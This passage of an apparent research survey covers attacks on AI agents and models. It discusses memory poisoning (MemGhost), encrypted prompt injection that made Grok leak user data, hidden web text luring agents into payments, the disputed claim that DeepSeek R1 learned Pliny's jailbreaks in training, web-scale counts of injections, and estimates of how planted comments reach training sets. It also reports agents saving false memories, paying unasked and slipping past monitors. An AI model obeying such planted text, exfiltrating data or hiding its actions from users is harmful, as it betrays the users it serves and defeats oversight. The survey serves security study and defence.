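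With one email per case, MemGhost succeeded against OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 in 87.5% of 56 cases when the agent checked the inbox on a schedule, and in 75.0% when the user asked for the check. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 71.4% and 48.2%. Simple handwritten injections never succeeded against either model, which shows how much practicing on an imitation agent helped. A determined real attacker is in a similar position, able to download OpenClaw and rehearse on it but limited to one attempt at the victim.

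The researchers measured these rates on 108 of 200 candidate cases. They kept only those in which a false memory, written directly into the agent's files, changed the behaviour of OpenClaw with GPT-5.4. The final step of the attack was therefore already known to work on that agent, so the rates don't apply to every lie an attacker might plant.

The defences tested didn't help much. A detector that screened incoming email missed about 92% of the attacks. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside text, still saved the false memory about half the time. A monitor that reviewed the agent's whole record of actions missed 93% of attacks on OpenClaw and 40% on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code.

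Having the user ask the agent to say what it had checked and done worked better, cutting the attack's success rate against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 from 75.0% to 1.8%. The agent still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, but it usually told the user, who could then delete it. The request is less useful for scheduled checks, because the user isn't there to make it and may not receive a message at all.

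MemGhost, a laboratory demonstration with no real victims, was one of several attacks on agents published that month. *The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) describes an attack that stole information from an assistant's memory without altering it. Anthropic's Claude kept a daily summary of the user's conversations and could search the full history, and Paul combined this access with Claude's web browsing tools. By Paul's account, Claude sent his name, employer and answers to security questions to an outside server during a conversation that looked normal.

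Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counts four attacks on agents within about ten days and attributes them all to the same flaw, but at least one had a different cause. Manifold Security found that any other browser extension could fake a user's click and set off built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome, including one that read Gmail, because Claude for Chrome never checked whether the click was real. That is a programming error with an ordinary fix, and it doesn't depend on a model confusing data with instructions.

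### Why poisoned memory lies between the two attacks

A poisoned memory entry keeps bringing back the attacker's instruction after the email is gone. In this way it resembles a successful training-time injection, but the model's weights haven't changed. The same model behaves normally for other users, and for the original victim once the entry is removed.

The saved entry can also be harder to recognise as an attack than the original email, because in later sessions it looks like the agent's own note about its user rather than a message from a stranger. A defence that marks outside text, such as spotlighting, would miss the entry unless the system had recorded where it came from.

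Some poisoned memories behave much like backdoors. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) describes hostile content that lies dormant in a searchable store until an agent retrieves it for a later task on a related subject, so the subject works as a trigger. The link between trigger and behaviour is a piece of stored text, whereas in a trained backdoor it is spread across the model's weights, where nobody can simply look it up.

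Agents don't always act on the false memories they save. In GhostWriter, another attack from July 2026, researchers at New Mexico State University got false memories into agents about 98% of the time, and the agents acted on them about 60% of the time, according to TIC's en la Web's *GhostWriter no es ciencia ficción* (2026). Agents attacked with MemGhost readily saved false memories about cybersecurity but sometimes declined to act on them later, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the models' safety training.

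A bad memory is easy to delete once someone finds it, but Zhang and colleagues assume that users rarely inspect what their agents have saved, which seems realistic. Users can read a text file directly, but may need special tools to examine memories in a vector database. Agents also revise their notes based on earlier ones, so a false entry may have produced others by the time anyone removes it.

### Encrypted instructions to Grok

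A filter that checks all incoming text can still miss an instruction if it is encrypted. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes such an attack on Grok, xAI's chatbot. The user asks Grok to summarise a web page that the attacker controls. The page contains encrypted text, the material needed to decrypt it and a request to do so.

Grok can run small programs in an isolated environment called a sandbox. In the demonstration, it ran the decryption there and followed the decrypted instructions to collect the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and prompts from the conversation, supposedly to build another decryption key. Grok then opened a web address containing this information, which sent it to the attacker. The user saw no warning or request for confirmation.

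Earlier attacks had disguised instructions with simple codes, which a language model can often decode by itself. The model can't decrypt strong encryption that way, so it has to run a program. Adversa argues that this helps the attacker because a filter that only classifies text can't decrypt the instructions, and because the decrypted text reaches the model as the output of its own program, which it treats as more trustworthy than a web page.

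The first claim follows from how encryption works. The second is plausible, but Adversa's write-up includes no comparison with the same instructions in plain text, so it's hard to tell how much the extra trust contributed. The page must also contain a readable request to decrypt something. Adversa suggests reviewing pages that combine encrypted text with such a request, but not blocking them automatically, since encrypted text has many legitimate uses.

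Adversa reported that the attack succeeded in roughly 40% of about 20 attempts, according to The AI Downside's *Grok Can Leak Your Chat History to a Web Page* (2026). With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 60%. Adversa used its own test conversation and reported no theft from real users.

Adversa AI reported the attack to xAI on 3 June 2026, and xAI acknowledged the report without giving a date for a fix. Adversa wrote again on 4 and 10 August and got no answer. It could still reproduce the attack on 19 August and published its account the next day, without the working attack text. xAI had responded similarly in 2024, when it closed a set of reports about injection flaws in Grok as "Informational", as Willison relates in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*.

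Adversa proposes that the software around the model block or question any outgoing request whose contents came from a fetched page or from decrypted text. This doesn't require a better filter. CaMeL, the two-model design from Google and ETH Zurich, applies the same principle. Adversa sells a product of this kind and reports that it stopped the attack in a coding agent, but the argument for the fix doesn't depend on that product. EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the Grok attack all needed a request to carry private data out of the system.

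Adversa also used encryption against Google's Gemini, but in that attack the user typed the hostile prompt to get forbidden content. The Gemini attack was therefore a jailbreak by direct injection, even though Adversa published both results under one name.

### Web pages that try to make agents pay

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, describes web pages that unknown attackers built. One page imitated the documentation for a piece of Python software that a programmer, or a programmer's agent, might look up after an error. The attackers had filled it with search terms so that it would rank highly in search results. Zscaler linked the page to ten repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub, each of which led to a similar website.

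An agent that opened the page would read that it needed a three-dollar licence key to clear the error. The attackers put this claim in off-screen text and in structured metadata, the machine-readable description that search engines use to interpret a page. Zscaler thinks some agents may give such metadata more weight than ordinary text. The page offered payment by card or cryptocurrency and produced a fake key after a cryptocurrency payment.

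Zscaler built a test agent with a browser and a payment tool, gave it no spending limit and ran it in a sandbox without real money. The agent paid with four of the 26 models tested: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many real agents have no payment tool or have to ask before using it, but a three-dollar charge could easily fit within a limit set to prevent large losses.

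Whether any agent paid outside the sandbox is unknown. The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the page requested, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier schemes. The page also showed the payment options to human visitors, so even a payment of the requested amount could have come from a person. The entry in the OECD's incident database, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), nevertheless reports "financial losses". Its summary is labeled as AI-generated, and Zscaler's account doesn't support the claim of losses.

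A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text instructed models to treat the fake address as the official one and rank it first. None of the 26 models accepted the site when Zscaler also supplied the real DeBank page. Without the real page, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when it appeared alongside other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. Checking against the real site therefore gives an assistant some protection.

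No vendor could fix these attacks with one patch, because the hostile text was on the attackers' own websites. Zscaler published the sites' addresses so that others could block them and added detection to its own products. Mascellino (2026) covered the findings on 6 July in a report also titled *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that by August criminals were developing injection tools aimed at agents. That report and the payment pages are good evidence of criminal intent, but they don't establish that the attacks make money.

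### Attempts, failures and silence

Security writers often call an attack "real-world" without saying which part was real. None of these cases has a confirmed victim. Researchers carried out EchoLeak and the Grok attack, which involved real products. The payment pages came from real attackers, but nobody has identified an agent that sent them money.

There may still be victims, because these attacks are hard to notice. EchoLeak kept its email out of Copilot's citations, and MemGhost's training rewarded silence. A company whose assistant leaked a file might learn of it only when the file turned up elsewhere, and might never trace the leak to the assistant. Vendors are better placed to detect attacks. Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so its statement that nobody exploited EchoLeak carries some weight, although the advisory lists only "No" and doesn't describe how the company checked.

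Published cases also cannot establish how common the attacks are. Suppose attackers make n attempts, a fraction p of them succeed, and someone discovers and publishes a fraction q of the successes. The expected number of public cases is then n × p × q. Ten public cases could come from 10,000 attempts if 10% succeeded (1,000 attacks) and 1% of those became public, or from 1,000 attempts if 2% succeeded (20 attacks) and half of those became public.

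Researchers' demonstrations don't help with this estimate because researchers choose their targets and rarely publish failed attacks. Competitions record failures too. *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, published by The Decoder, reports that contestants in a Gray Swan competition attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios and succeeded 12.7% of the time on average. This rate estimates p only for contestants who had set out to break those models and could keep trying. Web surveys can help estimate n by counting planted instructions on public pages, but they can't count hostile emails in private inboxes.

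## Reported cases of instructions learned in training

The best-known report of a released model learning an attacker's text in training is *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025). Figueroa and Pliny reported that R1, a reasoning model DeepSeek released in January 2025, dropped its safeguards when a user asked it to act on Pliny's published jailbreaks. They called this a real-world case of data poisoning.

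Pliny the Liberator is the pseudonym of someone who publishes ways around the restrictions of almost every major model. Marco Figueroa works for 0DIN. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, founded 0DIN in 2024 to pay researchers for finding security flaws in AI models.

The one-sentence prompt named Pliny, asked R1 to research what Pliny had published about freeing AI models, and told R1 to free itself and prove it. It didn't include any of the jailbreak templates. Figueroa and Pliny say that R1 had no live internet connection, so they concluded that it had learned the missing instructions in training. They identified the source as Pliny's public GitHub repository, which held jailbreaks for more than 25 models.

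They also cited a prediction by Dominick Romano, who hosts weekly discussions of AI on X. He said in late July 2024 that text planted in public data would take about six months to affect new models, and R1 came out about six months later. But any model released in early 2025 could have been trained on pages from the previous summer, so the timing would fit equally well if R1 had only learned who Pliny was.

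### Qwen 2.5-Max and the search tool

In the same weeks, Pliny announced an 11-word jailbreak of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max model. The Stack reported that it made the chatbot produce obscene rap lyrics. Pliny said the attack used the model's search tool to fetch text that Pliny had "seeded into the internet months ago".

Some observers called this training data poisoning, although Pliny hadn't used the term. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, called it indirect prompt injection because the hostile text came through search. He added that it could easily become data poisoning if a model were trained on the same GitHub pages.

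Simonovich's label describes the route well, but the attack had no victim in the usual sense, because the user wanted the restrictions gone. It was closer to a jailbreak that the user had stored online and told the model to fetch.

Both prompts relied on text that the user hadn't typed. Qwen could look that text up, but R1, if it really had no search, could only reproduce it from its training or make something up.

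### Whether R1 could have read the repository

It's quite plausible that Pliny's text was in R1's training data. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the company's own paper, reports that R1 started from a base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. DeepSeek didn't add AI-written text on purpose, but some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and the paper acknowledges that the base model may have learned from them. Published jailbreaks could have entered the training data in the same way.

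The paper also states that R1 can't use tools such as search engines. This supports Figueroa and Pliny's account, although a chat application can run a search itself and put the results into the model's context.

However, 0DIN had no access to the training data. Figueroa and Pliny inferred from R1's behaviour that it had trained on the repository, and they describe no comparison with another model or another name. They also describe what was planted as the repository in some passages and as the short prompt itself in others. A model that had memorised the repository would be recalling an attack, whereas one trained on the short prompt followed by an unrestricted answer would have something closer to a backdoor.

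Even if R1 did learn the repository, "poisoning" may be the wrong word, because it implies intent. Pliny claimed to have seeded the text that Qwen found, but nothing in the R1 account shows that anyone meant to get text into DeepSeek's training set.

### Explanations that don't need planted instructions

R1 may simply have learned Pliny's reputation in training. Pliny was already well known by May 2024, when, according to the blog post *The Man Who Breaks Every AI in Hours*, Pliny jailbroke OpenAI's GPT-4o within four hours of its launch. A model trained on news and social media from that year could have learned to associate the name with chatbots that ignore their rules, even if nobody had planted an instruction.

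R1 may not have needed even that much knowledge. The prompt already told it that Pliny had freed other models and what kind of answer was wanted, so R1 could have played along with any name in Pliny's place. There is some evidence that R1 was suggestible. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), researchers gave R1 32 sentences labelled as positive or negative and then asked it to label a new one. R1 was right 98% of the time when the labels were correct, but only 6% of the time when they were all wrong, because it followed the user's labelling. Labelling sentences is very different from giving up safeguards, but experiments on a model that accepts a premise this readily need a control.

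Several teams showed in early 2025 that R1's safeguards were also weak. *Thoughtology* tested four models on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and used another model to judge the answers. It then repeated the test with requests that R1 had rewritten as jailbreaks.

| Model | Harmful answers to plain requests | Harmful answers with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.0% | 72.5% |
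| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.0% | 66.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13.5% | 76.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.5% | 73.0% |

R1 failed more often than the other three models on plain requests, but all four failed at similar rates when jailbroken. R1 gave harmful answers to 58.8% of requests for misinformation but 5.3% of requests involving harassment, so a single demonstration is hard to interpret without knowing what the user asked for.

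Cisco, working with the University of Pennsylvania, ran an automated jailbreaking program on 50 HarmBench requests and found a way to get R1 to comply with every one. According to SecurityWeek, the same program succeeded on 26% of requests against OpenAI's o1 and between 36% and 96% against the other models. The 100% figure for R1 counts requests for which the program eventually found a jailbreak, not plain requests that R1 answered, so it does not show that R1 had no safeguards, as people sometimes imply.

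Another early test, *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), found that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe answers as OpenAI's o3-mini. The comparison makes o3-mini look somewhat safer than it is, because a separate filter rejected 44.8% of the test inputs, apparently before they reached the model.

R1 did have some restrictions that it could drop. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that R1 refused about 67% of risky questions, about ten percentage points below the best model tested, and classed none of R1's answers as harmful. DeepSeek itself rated R1's safety as moderate, comparable to a May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

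These rates give a rough idea of how much evidence a successful demonstration provides. If R1 would have answered 30% of the chosen requests anyway, one success would be unremarkable, but three in a row on unrelated requests would happen by chance about 2.7% of the time (0.3³). An ordinary jailbreak is much harder to rule out. If any prompt of this general kind worked 72.5% of the time, ten successes in a row would happen about 4% of the time (0.725¹⁰). Figueroa and Pliny don't report the number of attempts, so even this crude calculation isn't possible for their case.

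DeepSeek's later models remained easy to jailbreak. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reports that an updated R1 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. In *Security Stress Test*, the research group FAR.AI found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every plain harmful request but failed 98% to 100% of the time under attack. One public jailbreak written for its predecessor worked without changes. This doesn't show that the model learned the jailbreak's text in training, because a jailbreak pasted into the prompt doesn't require the model to remember anything.

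The R1 claim also came from people who stood to gain from it. 0DIN sells a scanner that tests models for security flaws, and its article about R1 advertises the company's products. Pliny's reputation depends on successful jailbreaks, and Pliny helped write the account of Pliny's own influence on the model. The observation could still be true, and someone who constantly jailbreaks models may well notice odd behavior before others do, but these interests are a reason to want an independent replication.

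Weak safeguards and a suggestive prompt seem to be the simplest explanation. R1 may also have memorized some of Pliny's text, but the published evidence doesn't show that this changed its answer.

### Grok and retrieval that looks like memory

The claim from July 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 dropped its restrictions at the mention of Pliny's name alone has no well-documented source. Grok 4 was also a poor model for demonstrating such an effect, because its restrictions were easy to bypass without the name. *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes obtaining prohibited material that month with only weak claims of an educational purpose. SplxAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems, found that without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), Grok 4 leaked restricted data and obeyed hostile instructions in more than 99% of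 the company's injection attempts.

Grok's search tool caused behaviour that could easily be mistaken for something learned in training. Willison (2025) described in February how Fabian Stelzer had discovered that posts on X could pair a made-up word with hidden instructions for Grok 3, which apparently searched X for relevant posts whenever it answered there. When a user later included that word in a question, Grok replied with a short poem advertising an AI product. To the user, this would look like a backdoor with a trigger and a payload, but the instructions came from a few public posts that Grok had retrieved.

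Grok 4 had a similar problem with questions about itself. Willison quotes xAI's explanation that when users asked for Grok's surname, it didn't have one, so it searched the web and picked up a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Willison notes in the same post that xAI responded by adding instructions for Grok to rely on its own knowledge about its identity and avoid searching for it. A user who saw only the answer might reasonably have thought that xAI had trained the model on the meme.

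Timing can help show whether a model got an instruction from training or from its context. If a model reacts to a word invented after it was trained, it must have got the instruction from its context. But an older instruction didn't necessarily come from training, because a search tool can also find pages that are years old. By early 2025, Pliny's repository was old enough to have reached a model through training or search.

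### Telling recall from retrieval and from a plain jailbreak

A proper test would start with plain requests that don't mention Pliny or ask the model to free itself, to measure how often the safeguards fail without the suspected prompt. The tester would then send the same requests with that prompt, many times each, measure any increase in failures, and look for the cause.

| Change to the test | If the model retrieves the text | If it memorised the text | If it knows only Pliny's reputation | If it plays along with any name |
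|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off search, saved memory and document access | Effect stops | Effect remains | Effect remains | Effect remains |
| Replace Pliny with an invented name | Effect stops | Effect stops or weakens | Effect stops or weakens | Effect remains |
| Turn off search and ask the model to continue a passage from the repository | No close match | Close match likely | No close match | No close match |
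| Train a matching model without the repository, but with news about Pliny | Effect remains if search is on | Effect stops | Effect remains | Effect remains |

The first change is easy for anyone who can run the model on their own computer. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so a tester could run it without internet access and know exactly what was in the context. In a company's chat application, turning off search may not remove every source of outside text.

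An invented name is nearly as easy to try, but detecting a difference may take many requests. If the invented name worked 72.5% of the time and Pliny's name worked 90% of the time, a tester would need about 75 independent requests under each name for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The invented name should also look like a plausible online handle, since a strange string might affect the model for other reasons.

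This control can't distinguish a memorised jailbreak from a memorised reputation, because an invented person has neither. A tester could distinguish them better by giving R1 the opening words of a distinctive passage from the repository and comparing how accurately it continues them with how accurately it continues similar passages written after its training. A close match would be good evidence that R1 had seen the passage, though it might have seen a copy elsewhere. A failure to match would be weaker evidence that it hadn't, because a model can be influenced by text that it can't recite.

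R1 also writes out its reasoning before it answers. Specific details from the repository in that reasoning would support the recall explanation if they weren't in the prompt. General talk about freedom and removing restrictions wouldn't support it, because the prompt had already suggested those ideas.

In Latent Space's podcast interview *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), Pliny claimed that training models against the repository embeds its text more deeply in their weights. Pliny also claimed that a decorative divider from the prompts had turned up in unrelated WhatsApp messages, which could be evidence of memorisation. If a model produced such an unusual string with no copy in its context, it had very probably seen the string in training. This would not establish that the string weakened the model's safeguards. Developers who train against jailbreaks usually pair them with refusals, so a model could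 remember the divider well and be more likely to refuse when it appears.

DeepSeek could search R1's training data to settle whether it contained the text. Outsiders would need to use a model whose training corpus is public. They could check how often the repository appears in that corpus and then try the prompt on the model. A positive result would make the R1 story more believable but would not prove it, since DeepSeek may have filtered its data differently.

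An easier test would be to compare DeepSeek's own models. According to Guo and colleagues, V3, R1 and an experimental version called R1-Zero all started from the same base model. If the base model had learned Pliny's jailbreaks, traces should appear in all three, unless later training had hidden them. If only R1 responded to Pliny's name, R1's own post-training would be the more likely cause. Figueroa and Pliny don't report trying the prompt on V3 or R1-Zero.

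The decisive experiment would be to train two models in the same way, one with Pliny's repository and one without, and compare their answers. Controlled experiments have shown that planted text can change a model's behaviour, but nobody has published this comparison for the repository. Retraining a model of R1's size would be very expensive. Training two small models would be affordable, but a negative result might only mean that they hadn't learned enough to recall a jailbreak by name.

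### Cases since R1

No better-documented case of a released model learning planted instructions seems to have appeared in 2026. A July 2026 review from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, INSS (2026), picks out four prominent real-world cases of data poisoning:

- Microsoft's Tay chatbot, from 2016
- a 2018 research study on predicting doses of the blood thinner warfarin
- attacks on web-scale datasets involving Wikipedia and the image collection LAION, from 2023
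- the Pravda network, which the review describes as state-level poisoning of AI and Wikipedia between 2014 and 2025

The list doesn't include R1 or anything from 2026. The warfarin case was a research study, and Microsoft's Tay chatbot learned from live conversations, so neither is a precedent for a model learning instructions from crawled pages and following them after release.

Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a security vendor's guide, calls data poisoning "no longer theoretical", though it reports that none of the surveys its writers checked gave a figure for how often it happens. One of the guide's examples is malware that researchers found in May 2026 in the top-trending model repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. This is a serious attack on people who download models, but such malware can do its damage as ordinary software, without a model having learned anything from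 it.

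## What the web contains and what reaches training sets

Published incidents don't show how much hostile text is on the web, but researchers can look for it in Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages that developers use to build many of their training sets. Researchers published two large searches of the archive in 2026.

### Instructions already on web pages

In April 2026, Google published the results of its search as *AI threats in the wild*. Its staff searched Common Crawl's monthly snapshots, which hold two to three billion pages each, for wording typical of prompt injections. Google's Gemini model then classified each match by its purpose and by whether the text fitted the rest of the page. Finally, people reviewed the results.

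The later steps were necessary because most of the matches weren't attacks. Research papers, blog posts and security articles quote injections to explain them, and a search for typical phrases also finds these. For example, *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, quotes many real injections. It begins with a note telling AI agents not to obey them. The note is also meant to steer AI systems, but it isn't an attack.

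Most of the genuine injections Google found were unsophisticated. Some were pranks, such as hidden text that would make an assistant tweet like a bird. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include useful context, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business over its rivals. Some injections tried to keep AI agents away, including one that lured them to a page that never finished loading. A few aimed to steal data or delete files on a user's computer. Google saw little sign that attackers had adopted the data-theft methods researchers published in 2025.

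The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the underlying counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Its post also doesn't mention adjusting for differences between the snapshots. In the same week, the security company Forcepoint reported more ambitious attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. One page contained a complete PayPal transaction with steps for an agent to carry it out. Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling, although neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

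*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports counts of prompt injections in about half of the October 2025 crawl, covering 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly a website). The researchers collected phrases from research papers and documented attacks, then varied the verbs and nouns to produce a list of 3,963 search phrases. The search returned 27,860 candidates, of which 12,075 remained after review. These were on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages in a million and one host in 87,000.

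The paper's main count is 15,387 validated instances. The additional 3,312 came from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, which the researchers queried for the same kinds of phrases. These cases help describe the injections, but they don't come from a broad sample of pages, so they can't be used to estimate how common injections are.

Even the page count overstates how many people plant injections. 54 templates account for 95% of the instances, and one of them, an instruction to write a story on a given topic, appears on 1,463 pages from only two hosts. A site operator can create hundreds of instances at once by adding a line to a shared page template.

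The researchers also sorted the instances by purpose. An instance can count under more than one heading.

| Apparent purpose | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or degrade its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose a visitor as an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override earlier instructions, with no clear further aim | 2,632 | 121 |
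| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Many of these injections seem to come from site owners who resent automated copying. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators placed 80.6% of the injections. Another 17.6% were in material that others supply to a platform, such as job advertisements, and only 1.8% were in comments and similar user posts. Some of the texts meant to protect a site forbid AI companies to train on the page. Such a ban might influence an agent that reads it, but not a model in pretraining.

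Many of these texts stay online long enough for several crawls to collect them. Khodayari and colleagues looked up the October pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection at that time. But when they revisited live pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections in ordinary page elements were gone. These findings are compatible because a survey at a single moment is more likely to include text that stays up for years than text that lasts a week.

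To test whether the injections work, the researchers took 100 pages containing them and gave each page to 13 models to summarise, once in each of four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. Models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with the page's HTML code, 1.1% with a structured snapshot of the displayed page, and 0.2% with the server's whole response. The highest rate was 8%, for models with at most eight billion parameters that received plain text.

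Khodayari and colleagues think plain text is riskier because the conversion removes the markup that would show a model that a sentence was hidden. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since about 20% of the HTML runs and 26% of the whole-response runs ended in an error, mostly because the input was too long for the model. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and then followed it anyway.

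These rates are far below those that trained attackers achieve in tests, which is unsurprising for stock phrases that nobody had tuned to a particular model. They also come from a summarising task, so they don't measure how often an agent with tools would take a harmful action.

### Why the counts are minimums

A search for known phrases can find only injections that use them, and neither group could measure what fraction of the injections in the archive its search caught. Khodayari and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on explicit injections because their search could miss instructions that were disguised, worded in unfamiliar ways, written in languages other than English, or placed inside images.

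Unit 42 identified 22 prompt injection techniques that attackers use on live websites. Some attackers encode an instruction, split it into pieces or put invisible characters between its letters, any of which can defeat a search for a fixed phrase. Others have the page add the instruction only after a browser has loaded it. Common Crawl stores what the server first sends, so the added instruction may never enter the archive.

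Common Crawl leaves out pages behind a login, sites that block crawlers and most social media. A hostile site can also detect AI agents and show the injection only to them, in which case Common Crawl receives a page without it.

The agreement between the two surveys doesn't make r more certain, because both began with similar phrases and would tend to miss the same things. The count also isn't a lower bound on attacks, because many of the instances are pranks or protests.

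Phrase searches are even less useful for finding text meant to poison a model. An attacker who relies on the model imitating its training data doesn't need to address the model. A comment claiming that one make of car is better than another contains no suspicious phrase and looks like millions of honest comments. Since nobody can count such text directly, researchers have studied how an attacker could get it into a training set.

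### Expired domains and timed edits

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) identifies two ways an attacker can be confident that planted material will enter a dataset. The first, which NIST also describes, is to buy expired domains that appear in a dataset's list of web addresses. Image collections such as LAION-400M and COYO-700M are vulnerable to this because they pair each caption with an image's address, and users download the images themselves.

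In 2023, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of either collection, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M, for $60 a year. Carlini and colleagues bought several expired domains that had hosted images in each dataset and recorded who requested the missing images. They served no images, but counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that anyone had already used the method and found none.

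Six datasets added cryptographic hashes after researchers notified their maintainers. Checking images against these hashes also rejects many harmless ones, because resizing an image or saving it in another format changes its hash. Of the 3.3 million images originally in one 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those still matched their original hashes.

The second method exploits the timing of Wikipedia's public copies. Developers generally train on these complete copies, which Wikipedia published twice a month. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, so a hostile edit made at a random time would probably disappear before the next copy was made. But the copying program worked through the articles in a predictable order, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a particular article.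 An edit made just before that moment would remain in the copy even if a volunteer soon reverted it.

Such an edit fails if it comes after the program has copied the article, or if someone reverts it before then. Using past reversion times and the errors in their predictions, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get hostile edits into 6.5% of English articles. Across the other languages they studied, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they acknowledged that bans and limits on rapid editing would probably keep a real attacker well below these levels. They recommended that Wikipedia copy articles in random order, or hold each copy back until moderators have had time to correct it.

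Common Crawl is harder to protect because it has no trusted original to check a new page against, and no moderator reviews changes across the whole web. An ordinary page can also change completely between crawls for innocent reasons. However, Common Crawl stores the text of each page, so someone who buys an expired domain can affect only later crawls.

Carlini and colleagues' work left open how much planted text would survive the curation that developers now apply to web pages before training.

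### From a comment section to a training set

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, July 2026) estimates this for comments on other people's websites. It assumes an attacker who uses a program to post comments on a great many pages, but who owns no websites, has no access to the developer's systems and doesn't know which pages a crawler will collect.

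Planted text has to pass three stages, and the chance that it reaches the training set is the product of the chances at each stage:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

"Injectable" means the attacker can place text on the page, and "captured" means the text remains after a program extracts the readable text from the page's code. The vertical bar means "given that", so each probability applies only to pages that passed the earlier stages.

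Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a recent web crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They simulated the attack by replacing existing comments in stored copies of pages with their own questions and answers, which averaged 37.5 words. Resiliparse, a widely used text extraction program, kept 71.9% of the inserted comments.

The remaining pages went through the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training set from the Allen Institute for AI. Rule-based filters, which check things like length, repetition and blocked addresses, kept 28.8% of the pages. A language filter kept 40.4% of those, mainly by removing pages that weren't in English. A classifier that scores writing quality then kept 47.1% of what remained. Together, the filters passed about 5.5% of the pages they received (0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471).

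The table applies these rates to a million crawled pages.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled pages | | 1,000,000 |
| Comment section present | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| Page passes language filter | 40.4% | 2,840 |
| Page passes quality filter | 47.1% | 1,340 |

About 0.13% of attempts therefore succeed. A common benchmark for a poisoning attack is 250 documents, because an earlier experiment created a backdoor with that many, regardless of the model's size. To place 250 documents at this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013).

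Most of those attempts would be on pages without a comment section, which a program could skip. An attacker who tried only pages that accept comments would need about 6,300 such pages (250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055)), a small number for software that posts spam.

The first stage of the estimate overstates the attacker's chances, because a page that displays comments may not accept new ones from strangers. In a separate, larger sample, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or about 23%, let people post without an account. If the attacker could post only on those pages, the success rate on random pages would fall to about 0.03%, and placing 250 documents would take roughly 820,000 attempts. The attacker would still need to post only about 6,300 comments, if these pages passed the filters as often as the others.

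Moderation could make a larger difference. Graf and colleagues confirmed that automated posting works on private copies of WordPress, the publishing software behind 85% of the pages with comments, set to allow anonymous comments. Many real sites run spam filters. If those filters and the site owners removed nine in ten comments before the crawler arrived, the attacker would have to post about 63,000 comments. The crawler also has to return to the page while the comment is still there, which the estimate doesn't account for.

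An attacker would probably gain more by choosing pages carefully than by refining the comments. Most of the filters evaluate the whole page, and a short comment is only a small part of it. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, using feedback on which had survived, but the survival rate didn't improve significantly. Because Dolma 3's filters are public, an attacker could instead run them on candidate pages and post only on those that pass.

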